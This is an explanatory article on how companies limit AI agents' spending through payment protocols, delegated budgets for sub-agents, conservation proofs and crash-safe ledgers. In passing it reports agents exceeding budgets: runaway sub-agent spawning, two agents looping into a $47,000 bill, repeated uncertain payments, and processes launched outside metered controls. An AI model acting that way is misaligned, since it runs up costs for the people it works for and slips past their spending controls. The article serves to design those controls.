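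The allowance renews every period. Sample values in Coinbase's developer reference set a period of one day and an end date millions of years away, so such a permission would effectively never stop renewing. The company can set a lifetime budget by making the period at least as long as the permission lasts, for instance $100 per 30 days with an end date 30 days after the start. It must also check for other permissions, because two with identical terms can coexist, and two $100 allowances presumably let the agent spend $200.

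Some wallets rely on a person's approval instead. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* introduced its Link wallet for agents in April 2026. A person had to approve every request, and Link then gave the agent a one-time card or payment token, which could be limited to an amount, a currency and a merchant. Stripe planned to let people set spending limits later and allow some purchases without further approval. Until then, only the person approving requests could keep a running total.

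A wallet has the same weakness as a card when it pays for a service that bills in arrears, because an agent with a $50 allowance can still run up a $400 invoice that is owed in full.

### Paying for each request over HTTP

x402 is an open protocol that avoids invoices by attaching a payment to each web request. Its name comes from 402, the web's error code for "Payment Required". A payment goes roughly like this:

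1. The agent's program requests something, such as a search, and the server replies with code 402 and a price.
2. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the program sends the request again with the signature attached.
3. Before it does the work, the server has the payment checked by an intermediary called a facilitator. The facilitator doesn't hold the money, as Cloudflare explains in its guide.
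4. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and x402's server returns the result with a record of the payment.

The wallet's signature approves the payment, and the protocol's pricing scheme that the seller uses determines how much the signature commits. In the "exact" scheme, the amount is fixed when the wallet signs, according to Coinbase's *CdpPaymentScheme*. In the "upto" scheme, the wallet signs a maximum and the seller charges the actual cost, which suits model calls because their cost isn't known beforehand. In an example from Base, a blockchain that supports these payments, the buyer authorizes up to $0.10 and pays $0.04.

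The signed maximum limits both payment and liability for that request, so if the work costs more than $0.10, the seller absorbs the difference. But neither scheme limits the number of requests, so only the wallet's balance limits total spending.

A third scheme makes frequent payments cheaper. *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues, 2026) describes how a buyer deposits money for a seller in an escrow contract. With each request, the buyer signs a voucher for everything it owes so far, and the seller later collects payment for many requests in one blockchain transaction. If ten requests cost one cent each, the tenth voucher is for ten cents and replaces the earlier ones. Each request still has its own maximum, but the deposit also limits the total the seller can collect. A $20 deposit therefore works as a $20 budget for that seller, as long as the agent can't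 add to it or make another deposit from the same wallet.

### Signed mandates and card-network tokens

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to let a merchant or card issuer verify that a person authorized an agent's purchase. It uses mandates, which are digital documents signed so that any tampering can be detected. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it may pay.

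For purchases made while the person is away, each mandate has two versions. The person first signs an open mandate, which contains only conditions. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that specific purchase. The merchant checks the purchase against the Checkout Mandate, and the company that supplies the payment credential (such as a card token) checks the Payment Mandate. All these checks must run in ordinary code, not in a language model. AP2 doesn't move the money itself, so a card payment still goes through the usual authorization, which commits the money.

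A sample mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows a payment of up to $200 to one merchant and expires after an hour. The $200 is an amount range, which limits each payment separately. AP2 also defines a budget, which caps the total of repeated payments under one mandate. To enforce a budget, the verifier has to add each new payment to all earlier ones, refuse the payment if the sum exceeds the maximum, and otherwise save the new total.

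The signature proves what the budget is, but only the verifier's records show how much is left. If a mandate allows cards from two suppliers, each would need to know what the other had approved, or the agent could spend the budget twice. The documentation also defines the amount range in whole cents but gives an example of 100.50, and it doesn't specify whether the budget is in cents or dollars. One program could enforce a budget of 10000 as $100 and another as $10,000.

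An agent might also reuse a mandate, signing one $200 purchase and then a second under the same open mandate before the first goes through. AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from manipulating a model. Yet its main protection against double spending is a rule that the AI-driven part of the agent must not sign overlapping purchases unless it has receipts showing that the earlier ones were rejected. Payment companies may reject the second purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A company that relies on an AP2 limit should therefore choose a supplier that rejects such purchases.

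Visa and Mastercard also issue tokens that an agent can use in place of a card number. Stripe can obtain one of these tokens for a virtual card it issues, but its guide doesn't describe a separate cumulative limit for the token. The company should set a cumulative limit on the underlying card and test whether token payments count towards it.

| Instrument | Limit on one payment | Limit on the total |
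|---|---|---|
| Prepaid credit | None from the credit itself | The balance plus any top-ups, with a delay |
| Virtual card | Optional | Optional, per period or lifetime |
| Coinbase spend permission | The remaining allowance | The allowance, which renews each period |
| x402, exact or upto | The signed amount or maximum | None beyond the wallet's balance |
| x402, batch settlement | A maximum per request | The deposit, for one seller |
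| AP2 amount range | Yes | None |
| AP2 budget | The remaining budget | Yes, if the verifier keeps a total |

### Why small purchases need a running total

A limit on each payment protects against one expensive mistake, but an agent's spending often consists of many cheap actions. If the research agent may pay up to $1 at a time, it can spend its whole $100 on 10,000 one-cent searches without coming near the limit. At the pace of Mandiant's accounting agent, which made 15,000 calls in under an hour, that would take less than 40 minutes, and the limit would not stop further payments.

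Transaction fees used to discourage tiny payments. Whiteside and colleagues want to remove that obstacle so that agents can make thousands of purchases for fractions of a cent each. As payments become cheaper, a per-payment limit becomes a poorer guide to total spending.

The company also has less information about a payment than a gateway has about a model call. When an agent uses a Stripe card, the approval program receives the merchant's name, category and location, the amount, and any labels the company attached to the card. It can block a restaurant charge from an agent that should be booking flights. But if the agent buys $50 of model credit, the program receives one request for $50 and no information about the hundreds of calls the credit will pay for. A gateway receives the model's name and token count for every call, and the task if the company labels it, so it can detect an agent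 that keeps sending the same failing request.

A gateway has no record of a purchase that the agent makes directly from a merchant, so a company whose agent both calls models and buys things needs limits on both the gateway and the card. It can split the budget, for example with $70 for the gateway and $30 for the card. Alternatively, its approval program can use the label on the card to identify the agent, look up the remaining balance in the gateway's ledger, reserve the purchase amount there and decline anything that doesn't fit. This keeps one total for both kinds of spending, but the program has to finish within Stripe's two-second limit, and the merchant's final charge can still be higher than the amount reserved.

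## How a budget should pass to sub-agents

A per-agent limit can fail to cap a run's total spending when agents start sub-agents. Suppose the company sets a $100 limit for every agent, and the research agent starts three sub-agents to cover battery chemistry, recycling plants and regulation. Each of these starts three more. The run now has 13 agents with $100 each, so together they can spend $1,300 without any agent exceeding its limit.

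In general, suppose every agent has a budget of B and starts k others, down to d levels below the first agent. The run then has 1 + k + k² + … + k^d agents, and the company's exposure, meaning the most it could have to pay, is:

exposure = B × (k^(d+1) − 1) / (k − 1)

This holds for k above 1. If each agent starts one other, exposure is B × (d + 1). In the example, B is $100, k is 3 and d is 2, which gives $100 × 26 / 2 = $1,300. One more level would bring the total to 40 agents and $4,000, and a second would bring it to 121 agents and $12,100.

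Operators can restrict k and d. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* for Codex, its coding agent, lists defaults of six agent threads (conversations between one agent and the model) open at once and one level of sub-agents. These limits keep the tree small at any moment, but k is the total number of sub-agents that an agent ever starts. If the main agent closes each sub-agent when it finishes and opens another, sixty could run over a day. If each gets its own copy of the $100 budget, the session could cost $6,100.

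Codex's default instructions also discourage the model from starting sub-agents unless the user asks for them, according to Vaughan's personal blog post *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*. An instruction like this reduces spawning but can't cap it. Vaughan cites a public bug report in which Codex created 248 sessions in two days and used up a weekly allowance 20 to 50 times faster than a single agent would.

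### Four inheritance rules

A budget can also pass to sub-agents as a shared pool, rather than as a copy of the limit. The research agent and all its descendants then spend from one balance of $100.

With a budget split, each parent moves part of its remaining budget to a sub-agent and can no longer spend that part. The research agent might keep $10 and give each of its three sub-agents $30. Each of those could then keep $6 and start three agents with $8 each. The 13 budgets add up to $100.

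Another rule is to give each agent a limit and count each expense against the limits of the agent that incurs it and all its ancestors, up to the research agent. The limits could be $100 for the research agent, $50 for each of its sub-agents and $20 for each agent below them. These add up to $430, but total spending can't exceed $100 because every expense counts against the research agent's limit.

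The table shows how each of the four rules works out for the tree of 13 agents, if the program reserves the most each call could cost and agents on the lowest level can't start others.

| Rule | Most that all 13 can spend | Most that one runaway on the lowest level can spend | If another agent on that level stays idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | $1,300 | $100 | Its $100 goes unused, but the others lose nothing |
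| Shared pool | $100 | $100 | The others can spend the money |
| Budget split | $100 | $8 | Its $8 goes unused unless it returns the money |
| Charging every ancestor | $100 | $20 | The others can spend the money, up to their own limits |

A runaway agent does the most harm to other agents when they all draw on a shared budget. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) recounts a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. At that average rate, a shared budget of $100 would have run out after about 34 minutes, stopping all four agents. With four separate budgets of $25, the pair would have stopped after spending $50, leaving $50 for the other two.

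A split requires the parent to predict what each part of the work will cost, and the models that Lin and colleagues tested usually guessed too low. Splitting also leaves each sub-agent with money it can't spend. With $8, a sub-agent whose conversation grew like the research agent's could make 49 calls and have $0.28 left, which may not cover the next call because that could cost up to $0.36. The nine agents on the lowest level would together hold $2.54 that no agent can use until they return it.

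Charging every ancestor limits a runaway agent without reserving money for idle ones, but it doesn't guarantee any agent a minimum. Two of the research agent's sub-agents, together with the agents below them, could spend $50 each and leave nothing for the third. If only the research agent has a limit, this works like a shared pool. If the sub-agents' limits add up to no more than the parent's budget and the parent doesn't spend that money itself, charging every ancestor protects each sub-agent as well as a split does.

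Under a hard cap, sub-agents should not each receive a copy of the parent's budget, but a company can easily end up with this arrangement by setting limits one agent at a time. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all of them offered step limits and timeouts, but none had a conservation rule for delegated budgets.

### Shared pools in Docker's software and Codex

Docker chose shared pools for its agent software because separate allowances would multiply the limit by the number of agents. A developer can set named budgets for groups of agents as well as one for the whole run. Each agent's spending counts against every budget that covers it, which resembles charging every ancestor, except that the developer defines the groups in advance. When any of these budgets runs out, the whole run stops. A small budget for one risky agent therefore limits how much that agent can waste,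 but the agent can still stop all the others by using it up.

Codex has a token budget that agents share. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file, lists this "rollout budget" as under development and off by default. A developer who turns it on must set a limit. Codex then reminds the model of the budget, by default each time the agents use another tenth of it. The developer can also weight the tokens the model reads differently from those it writes.

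The input and output weights both default to 1, so the weighted token count doesn't track spending. At the research agent's prices, output costs five times as much as input. With weights of 1 for output and 0.2 for input, each weighted token would cost $15 per million, and a $100 budget would equal about 6.67 million weighted tokens. This conversion fails if the agents use models with different prices. The sample file lets developers choose another default model for sub-agents, but the budget has only one pair of weights.

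According to Vaughan, who quotes OpenAI's descriptions of its code changes, all threads in a session draw on one ledger and sub-agents have no allocation of their own. When the ledger runs out, threads "can finish their current response before observing the exhausted ledger", and each stops the next time it records usage.

Vaughan estimates the overshoot at 20,000 tokens for ten threads each writing 2,000 tokens, but this omits input tokens, which also count. Ten agents could each be making a call like the research agent's fiftieth, with 100,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. If every input token counts, the calls in progress could add about a million tokens at OpenAI's default weights, ten times the limit in its sample file. Vaughan gives the default input weight as 0.1, which would reduce the total to about 105,000.

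When the ledger is exhausted, the main agent stops too, perhaps before it has combined the sub-agents' findings. To prevent this, a company could keep $10 for the main agent and put $90 in a pool for its sub-agents. Codex's single ledger doesn't allow this split, but a gateway could do it with two keys. Vaughan also notes that, as of September 2026, users couldn't look up the remaining balance. The reminders go only to the model.

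### Why conservation bounds the whole tree

A budget split keeps total spending within the original budget if every agent follows the same rule. For an agent a, let B(a) be its budget and s(a) the amount it has spent itself. Its children are all the agents it has started, including those that have finished. The rule is:

s(a) + sum of B(c) over all children c ≤ B(a)

Let T(a) be the total spending of a and all its descendants. The claim is that T(a) ≤ B(a) for every agent in the tree. The proof is by induction, starting with the agents that have no children:

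1. If a has no children, T(a) equals s(a). The rule then reduces to s(a) ≤ B(a), so the claim holds.
2. If a has children and the claim holds for all of them, each child's branch has spent at most B(c). So T(a) = s(a) + sum of T(c) ≤ s(a) + sum of B(c) ≤ B(a), where the last inequality is the rule itself.
3. The tree is finite, so repeating step 2 one level at a time eventually reaches the first agent. Its budget therefore bounds the spending of the whole tree.

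In the example, each agent on the lowest level can spend at most $8. Each agent one level up and its three sub-agents can together spend at most $6 + 3 × $8 = $30, and the whole tree at most $10 + 3 × $30 = $100. Neither k nor d appears in the bound, so the company doesn't need to know how many sub-agents the research agent will start.

The program must apply the rule before every expense and before creating every new sub-agent. If the research agent has spent $10 and given $60 to sub-agents, it has $30 left for either purpose. The program must check the budget and deduct the amount in a single step, or two requests could both pass, as happened with Khan's three workers. Once a sub-agent finishes and nothing in its branch can spend any more, the program can replace the sub-agent's budget in the sum with what the branch spent, which frees the rest for the parent.

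### Several resources at once

The same proof works when a budget covers money, tokens, searches and computer hours. The budget becomes a list of amounts, and the rule must hold separately for each one. An agent that has used up its searches can't search again, even if it has tokens left.

The number of sub-agents can be an item on this list. Creating a sub-agent uses one unit of the parent's allowance, plus any units the parent passes to it. In the tree of 13, the research agent needs an allowance of 12 because it creates three sub-agents and passes three units to each, which uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12. The agents on the lowest level receive zero units, so they can't create any others.

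This limit is useful even when the program already conserves money. Each additional agent increases the possible overshoot, because it can have a call in progress when a shared pool runs out. Splitting the money into many small budgets may also make each one useless. A sub-agent that starts with a copy of the research agent's full conversation could need $1.15 for its first call, so a budget of $1 would buy nothing. If someone mistakenly copies the $100 budget to every sub-agent, an allowance of 12 sub-agents still limits total exposure to $1,300 (13 × $100), however the tree branches.

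Deadlines and nesting depth shouldn't add up in this way. Three sub-agents that work in parallel for an hour finish in an hour, so a parent can pass its own deadline to all of them. Each sub-agent's nesting limit should be one level lower than its parent's. Working time in Docker's budgets, unlike a deadline, does add up, because Docker sums the duration of every agent's turns.

### Allocations that fit and an agent that overspends

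Ye and Tan tested conservation with three agents that worked in sequence: a researcher, an analyzer and a reporter. An orchestrator, the component that hands out the work, divided at most 100,000 tokens among them and limited the researcher to six web searches. Across 50 topics in technology, science, business, health and society, they found no conservation violations. In one run, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the program halted it.

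Both findings can hold because they concern different quantities. The conservation check adds up the budgets that the orchestrator hands out and passes if the total is no more than 100,000 tokens, however much the agents then use. The orchestrator applies this check when it creates the budgets, so correct code should pass 50 times out of 50, and those passes are not evidence about spending. The halted agent broke another condition, that an agent's spending must stay within its own budget. The first step of the proof fails without that condition.

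Ye and Tan's formal definition requires that total consumption not exceed the total budget. They don't report whether the run with the overspending agent met this condition. It did if the other two agents used a combined 44,000 tokens or less. If those two had a combined budget of 60,000 tokens and used all of it, the run used 116,000.

The agent could overspend because the program counted tokens only after each call. A program can prevent this by reserving the most a call could cost before making it. Ye and Tan are therefore too pessimistic in arguing that contracts cannot prevent one expensive call from exceeding the budget. Their reason is that usage is unknown until the call returns, and they mention output limits only as a way to make cost ceilings approximate.

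Without reservations, the possible overshoot grows with the number of agents. If each of n agents can exceed its own budget by at most o, the same induction gives:

total spending ≤ B + n × o

If 13 agents each run over by one 40-cent call, spending under the research agent's $100 budget can reach $105.20. Ye and Tan recommend reserving 10–15% for coordination and unexpected costs. On a 100,000-token budget, that would be 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, a little less than this one agent's overrun of 16,000.

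Their rule for delegation also leaves out the parent's own token use, requiring only that the sub-agents' budgets fit within the parent's. An orchestrator could give its sub-agents all 100,000 tokens, use another 10,000 to combine the results, and still satisfy the rule. The reserve prevents this only if the program limits the orchestrator's own use to that amount.

The limits don't appear to have damaged the work. The quality scores of the limited agents varied less than those of agents without limits, with a standard deviation of 1.75 compared with 9.07. One failed run accounts for much of the difference, and without it the variance was only 1.4 times lower. The limited agents also received prompts about their remaining budget, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the split from that of the prompts.

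### Checking a plan before any model call

A program can also check all the budgets in a plan before it spends anything. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding system that first decides which agents will do which tasks, then applies the conservation rule, including the parent's own costs, to the whole plan. If any budget doesn't fit, the system does not run the plan. The check goes through each task and each link between tasks once, so it remains fast for large plans.

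Each budget has six items: iterations, calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs (passing work from one agent to another). In one of their examples, an orchestrator divides its budget among a researcher, a coder and a tester:

| Item | Orchestrator's budget | Total for the three workers | Left for the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Calls | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Tokens | 500,000 | 160,000 | 340,000 |
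| Seconds | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| Retries | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Handoffs | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Every item fits, but the orchestrator has no iterations or calls left for itself, so the plan works only if the orchestrator is ordinary code that needs none. The handoff limit is the closest thing to a limit on the number of sub-agents. If starting a worker counted as a handoff, the orchestrator would need three handoffs, and the check would reject this plan.

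Agents can overspend even when their plan fits the budget. The proof by Talluri and colleagues also relies on a tracker that holds each agent to its own budget during the run, and it assumes that every tool call has a fixed cost, whereas the cost of model calls varies. If the system has only the average cost of a call, the theorem bounds average total spending, so an occasional run could still go far over budget. Reserving the maximum cost of each call would restore the firm limit, because the proof's induction needs only an upper bound on that cost.

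In Agent Contracts, Ye and Tan's orchestrator checks the budgets when it hands them out, before the workers start. Talluri and colleagues say that Agent Contracts enforces conservation only after agents have consumed resources, but the difference from their own check is smaller than that. If the plan is complete, their system can reject it before even the orchestrator has made a model call. An agent that decides halfway through a task to start another agent needs a new check at that moment. This adds little delay, because a budget check during the run takes 0.65 microseconds. Talluri and colleagues have not yet run the full system on the standard coding benchmarks.

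### Charging the full chain of ancestors

Under the rule that charges every ancestor, a call by an agent on the lowest level goes like this:

1. The program works out that the call could cost up to $0.36.
2. It checks that this amount fits within what remains of the agent's $20, its parent's $50 and the research agent's $100. If any of the three can't cover it, the program refuses the call.
3. It reserves $0.36 against all three limits in the same step as the check.
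4. After the call, it replaces all three reservations with the actual charge of $0.31.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software that starts agents and carries out their actions. The runtime applies every charge to the acting agent and all its ancestors. Before a model call, it reserves one call and the maximum number of tokens. When the operator has set explicit limits for a task, a sub-agent's limits can't be looser than its parent's.

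Agent libOS also deals with a less obvious way to duplicate a budget. Many runtimes can save an agent's state and later start a second agent from it. Suppose the research agent saves its state after spending $10 and then spends another $80. If the second agent inherits the saved balance, it has $90 to spend, although only $10 of the original budget remains. Agent libOS requires the saved budget to come out of what the second agent's current parent has left, so a parent with $10 couldn't fund the $90.

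Zhang's counters cover calls, tokens, data transfers and computing time, but not money. They count a model call and its automatic retries as one call. To enforce a $100 limit, a company would have to add a dollar counter and make sure each reservation covered the retries.

Charging every ancestor requires each call in the tree to update the research agent's counter, so all the agents need a fast and reliable connection to it. A shared pool has the same requirement. If the budget is split, agents on different machines can keep separate counts and contact the parent only to receive or return money. A split therefore suits agents that are far apart, while charging every ancestor is the better default when all calls already pass through one gateway.

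### Sub-agents that a runtime does not count

A runtime can apply these rules only to sub-agents that it knows about. It normally creates a sub-agent when the model uses a particular tool, and it counts that sub-agent from the start. Agents that start as separate processes, scheduled jobs or hosted services aren't created through this tool.

A coding agent can launch a second agent program from its shell, and the runtime handles this like any other command. The new program opens its own session, and in Docker's software, unrelated sessions have independent allowances. This can happen without anyone trying to evade the limit, for example when a project's build script launches an agent to write release notes.

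How much a process started by an agent can spend depends on the credentials it inherits. In OpenAI's sample configuration file for Codex, commands by default inherit all environment variables, the settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. These include variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, which often hold API keys. Developers can turn on a filter that removes them. Codex's sandbox for writing to a workspace blocks network access by default, so a process inside it can't reach a paid service unless someone changes that setting.

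If the inherited key belongs to the run's gateway budget, the new process spends from the same balance as its parent. The runtime still doesn't count the process, but the gateway keeps its spending within the original budget, which an ordinary provider key would not do.

A scheduled job may start after the research agent has finished and the runtime has discarded its counters. If the agent schedules a nightly job and each run gets a new $100 budget, thirty nights could cost $3,000. Each run would look normal on its own, so the company would notice the problem only by adding up the runs or recording which agent created the job.

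A hosted agent runs on another company's computers, so the runtime doesn't count its model calls or any sub-agents it starts. A fixed price per request solves this, as it does for tools that spend money themselves. If the service charges by usage, the parent should set aside a maximum amount, and the service has to stop when it reaches that amount. An estimate from the service isn't enough, because the bill can exceed it.

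### Creating an agent as a metered action

To close these gaps, creating an agent must itself be a metered action, and a sub-agent that receives no budget from its parent must have a budget of zero. The part of the system that enforces this has to be out of the agents' reach, for example in the gateway:

1. The parent asks the gateway for a new sub-agent, with a certain amount of money and a certain number of further sub-agents.
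2. The gateway identifies the parent by its credential and checks both amounts against what the parent has left.
3. It deducts them and issues a credential for the sub-agent, which works only up to the new budget.
4. It refuses any paid call that arrives without a valid credential.

Ye and Tan's contracts similarly become active only if the resources for them are available. The zero default matters more, because it doesn't depend on detecting every new agent. A runtime may never detect a process that a build script started. But if that process has no credential and every route to a paid service passes through the gateway, it can't buy anything.

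A scheduled job should get its full budget when the parent creates it. The research agent could give a nightly job $15, enough for thirty runs at 50 cents each. This lifetime budget would be separate from the research agent's remaining money, and the job would stop when the $15 ran out. Giving the job 50 cents every night from an unlimited source would be another copy rule, applied over time.

Under this rule, useful scripts that call a model will fail until someone gives them a budget. Giving every unknown agent a default allowance, as Redpanda's default budget does, would avoid this, but exposure would again grow with the number of agents. If unknown agents must be able to spend something, they should all share one small pool. A hundred agents sharing a $5 pool could spend $5 in total, whereas a default allowance of $5 each would let them spend $500.

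## Keeping delegated budgets intact when messages are lost or programs crash

Under the conservation rule, a parent can take back a sub-agent's unspent money once nothing in the sub-agent's branch can still spend. A program that runs all the agents itself can check this directly. When the agents run on several machines, however, a message can arrive late, twice or not at all, and a machine can crash after making a payment but before recording it. The parent may then take back money that the sub-agent has already spent.

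### How two payments become three

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how this can happen with a budget of two units, each enough for one payment. (Both are affiliated with Accentrust, a company that develops technology for governing agents.) A coordinator gives one unit to worker A and one to worker B, which is a correct split. Then:

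1. Worker B makes its payment.
2. Worker A reserves its unit and sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller, the program that manages the workers, waits for a set time, assumes that A has died and refunds A's unit to the coordinator.
4. Worker B spends the refunded unit.
5. A's original payment completes.

The workers have made three payments with a budget for two, although each calculation was correct given the messages the controller had received.

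The overshoot can be much larger than one payment. If a network fault drops every reply but no requests, each payment goes through, and each timeout then refunds it to the worker's balance. With a 30-second timeout, a worker making $1 payments one after another could spend $120 an hour until someone repaired the fault, whatever its budget. A refund also must not depend on anything the agent controls, such as whether a worker is still running, because the agent could then use refunds to raise its budget.

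Agents often repeat a call when they don't know whether it worked. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and messages, and left the outcome uncertain in four ways. The agents repeated an equivalent call in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, and in 58% of the runs where the confirmation was lost. A repeated payment comes out of the remaining budget, but if the first payment's amount has already been returned to the budget, the total can go over the limit.

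### Why no timeout is long enough

When the timeout ends, either the payment never happened or it happened and the reply is late. The controller has received the same messages in both cases, so any rule it follows must treat them alike. A refund is safe in the first case but causes overspending in the second. A longer timeout makes the second case rarer but can't rule it out, because a network failure can delay a request until the connection returns.

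The remedy is to keep the money reserved until there is proof that the payment succeeded or that it can never happen. If no proof arrives, the company can write the money off but can't spend it again. *AID-Guard* (2026), a separate design for authorizing agents' actions, likewise doesn't treat a missing response as a sign that nothing happened.

Khan's reservation counter uses a simple version of this remedy, treating the whole reservation as spent when a call fails. That is probably good enough for model calls. If one in a hundred of the research agent's 180 calls lost its reply, the program would write off about $1.09 of the $100 budget, and some of that would have paid for calls that did run. A more elaborate protocol is worth using for larger purchases, or when a company needs to recover money from machines that have stopped responding.

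### One purchase from start to finish

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a budget consists of exclusive credits, which have only one owner at a time. Suppose the research agent gives $30 to a sub-agent on another machine, and the sub-agent orders data on recycling plants that could cost up to $8:

1. The research agent's machine subtracts $30 from its balance and saves a numbered transfer. Neither machine can spend the money until the other one accepts it. If the message arrives twice, the number shows that it is the same transfer, so the sub-agent doesn't get another $30.
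2. The sub-agent's machine sets aside $8 for the order. It saves this reservation to disk with the seller's name, the details of the order and a unique ID.
3. In one saved step, the machine moves the $8 into quarantine, for money that may already be spent, and signs a permit for the order. Only then does it send the order to the gateway.
4. The gateway checks the permit and the ID. If it has already accepted an order with this ID, it returns the stored result instead of buying the data again.
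5. After the purchase, the gateway returns a signed receipt for the actual price, $6.50.
6. The sub-agent's machine checks the receipt against the reservation, records $6.50 as spent and makes the other $1.50 available. A second copy of the receipt has no effect.

Because the machine saves each step before acting on it, it can work out what to do after a crash:

| When the machine crashes | What happens to the $8 |
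|---|---|
| Before it saves the reservation | The money is still available, since no order went out |
| After the reservation, before quarantine | The machine's own records prove that it never sent the order, so it can release the money |
| After quarantine, before sending | The money stays in quarantine until the gateway proves that the purchase can't happen |
| After sending, before settlement | The machine looks up the order by its ID and settles it if there is a receipt |

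In the third case, $8 is tied up for an order that the machine never sent. Moving the money into quarantine after sending would avoid this, but a crash between the two steps could then make a real purchase look like an unsent one. A cleanup job that released old reservations would return the money, but it would have the same result as a timeout refund.

Before quarantined money can be released, the gateway must permanently block the order and then certify that it never accepted the order. A message that the gateway has no record of the order isn't enough, because the order could still arrive.

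The protocol also gives each credit a generation number to stop outdated workers from buying anything. If the sub-agent's machine goes silent, the controller can raise the number at the gateway, which then refuses new orders with the old number, even if the machine comes back. Raising the number doesn't cancel orders that the gateway has already accepted, and their money stays in quarantine. Once every old order has been settled, ruled out or written off, a replacement worker can receive what is left.

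If the generation number were checked only in the controller's database, an outdated worker could still send orders to the gateway, which would have no basis for refusing them.

### The ledger equation

At every moment, including during a crash, the protocol accounts for the whole budget:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

The amounts below show how the research agent's $100 might be divided partway through its work.

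| Term | Meaning | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Money that an agent owns and can spend or pass on | $20 |
| In transit | Money that has left one owner but that no other has accepted | $30 |
| Reserved | Money set aside for calls that no machine has yet cleared for sending | $2 |
| Quarantined | Money set aside for calls that may have happened | $5 |
| Committed | Charges confirmed by signed receipts | $40 |
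| Forfeited | Money written off because the outcome of a call stayed unknown | $3 |
| Issued | The original budget | $100 |

A ledger that recorded only confirmed charges would show $60 remaining, although the agents can spend only $20 right now. Forfeited money never becomes available again, even if a late receipt shows that the call cost less than expected. The equation, like the conservation rule, holds separately for each resource.

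The ledger can balance even when real spending exceeds the budget, for example if a seller charges $12 for an order with an $8 reservation and reports only $8. Zhu and Wang therefore also require every real purchase to match exactly one reservation and cost no more than the amount reserved. Under those conditions:

confirmed charges + the most that unresolved calls could cost ≤ committed + quarantined + forfeited ≤ issued

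Here, "unresolved" includes calls whose money the company has written off. In the example, the company can owe at most $48 so far: $40 in confirmed charges, $5 for calls in quarantine and $3 for forfeited ones.

### Why separated machines need their shares in advance

Suppose two machines share a pool with $1 left, and the network connection between them fails. If each may approve spending from its own records, either would approve a $1 request that arrived while the other was idle. If both receive a $1 request, neither can detect the other's, so both approve and together they spend $2.

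Zhu and Wang use this argument to prove that no protocol can let both machines spend the same unassigned dollar during a network failure and also guarantee that only one of them does. Choosing at random doesn't help, because both could choose to spend it. The machines must either stop spending until the connection returns or each have their own share of the budget before the failure.

Advance shares come from an older database technique called escrow, which Patrick O'Neil described in 1986. Escrow lets several transactions change the same quantity at once by first reserving what each needs. Later versions gave shares to devices that were sometimes offline. For example, a shop with 100 items in stock could let each of two offline tills sell up to 50, so together they would never sell more than 100. Zhu and Wang's protocol adds rules for passing shares from agent to agent and for keeping money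 reserved while the outcome of an outside payment is uncertain.

This protection can leave budget stranded where no agent needs it. If the company splits $100 equally among ten machines and the network then fails, three busy machines can spend only $30 in total, while the other $70 stays on machines that may be idle. Transfers can move that money once the connection returns, but money in quarantine may stay blocked indefinitely if the seller never confirms what happened.

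Companies can reduce this problem by giving larger shares to machines that are likely to need them and moving money before a planned disconnection. For large purchases, they can also use services that let them look up the result later. A faulty or malicious sub-agent could still tie up its whole share in unresolved purchases, so Zhu and Wang advise limiting how much each sub-agent can reserve.

### Two parents and one credit

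A sub-agent can also receive work from two parents. Suppose the battery chemistry and regulation sub-agents both send their findings to a writing agent, and each message lists a $20 credit for the writing. If both messages refer to the same credit, a program that adds the two amounts gives the writer $40 to spend instead of $20.

To prevent this, Zhu and Wang treat a credit as a set of distinct units. Suppose every cent in the research agent's budget is numbered. If both messages refer to cents 2,001 to 4,000, they describe the same $20 credit. If the second message refers to cents 4,001 to 6,000, the credits are separate, and the writer can merge them into one $40 credit. The merge must use up both originals in one step, or someone could spend them again. A real program can store ranges or other compact records instead of listing every cent.

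An agent doesn't gain any money just by receiving another agent's findings, so the program has to record who owns each credit separately from who depends on whose work. When Zhu and Wang tested a deliberately weakened model that accepted outdated credit certificates and skipped the overlap check, four units of budget became eight.

### Why a permission is not a balance

A signed token can prove that a parent allowed its sub-agent to spend "up to $20", but it doesn't show whether anyone has already spent the money. As with the copy rule, the parent can give the same permission to two sub-agents, which can then spend $40 together without either exceeding its limit.

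*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses a chain of signed blocks to show who delegated what to whom. Each agent can narrow the permissions it received before passing them on. In one example, an orchestrator with a $5 limit gives a research agent a 50-cent limit, and the research agent gives a short-lived helper a 10-cent limit. A block that would raise the limit fails verification. In a test, the software rejected all 100 attempts to widen permissions.

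Those amounts are ceilings for individual tokens, and the services that check the tokens don't add up spending. The orchestrator could give twenty research agents 50 cents each, for a total of $10, and every token would be valid. A single agent could also exceed its limit over several calls if nothing else kept count. Prakash leaves enforcement of the total to the runtime. An agent can add a final block with the amount it spent, but by default nobody else checks the figure.

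Prakash also reports that the protocol rejected all 600 attacks in a security test. The six types of attack included forged tokens, expired tokens and excessive delegation depth, so the result is good evidence that agents can't widen their permissions. None of the attacks used several valid tokens that together exceed the budget, so the test doesn't show whether the protocol limits total spending.

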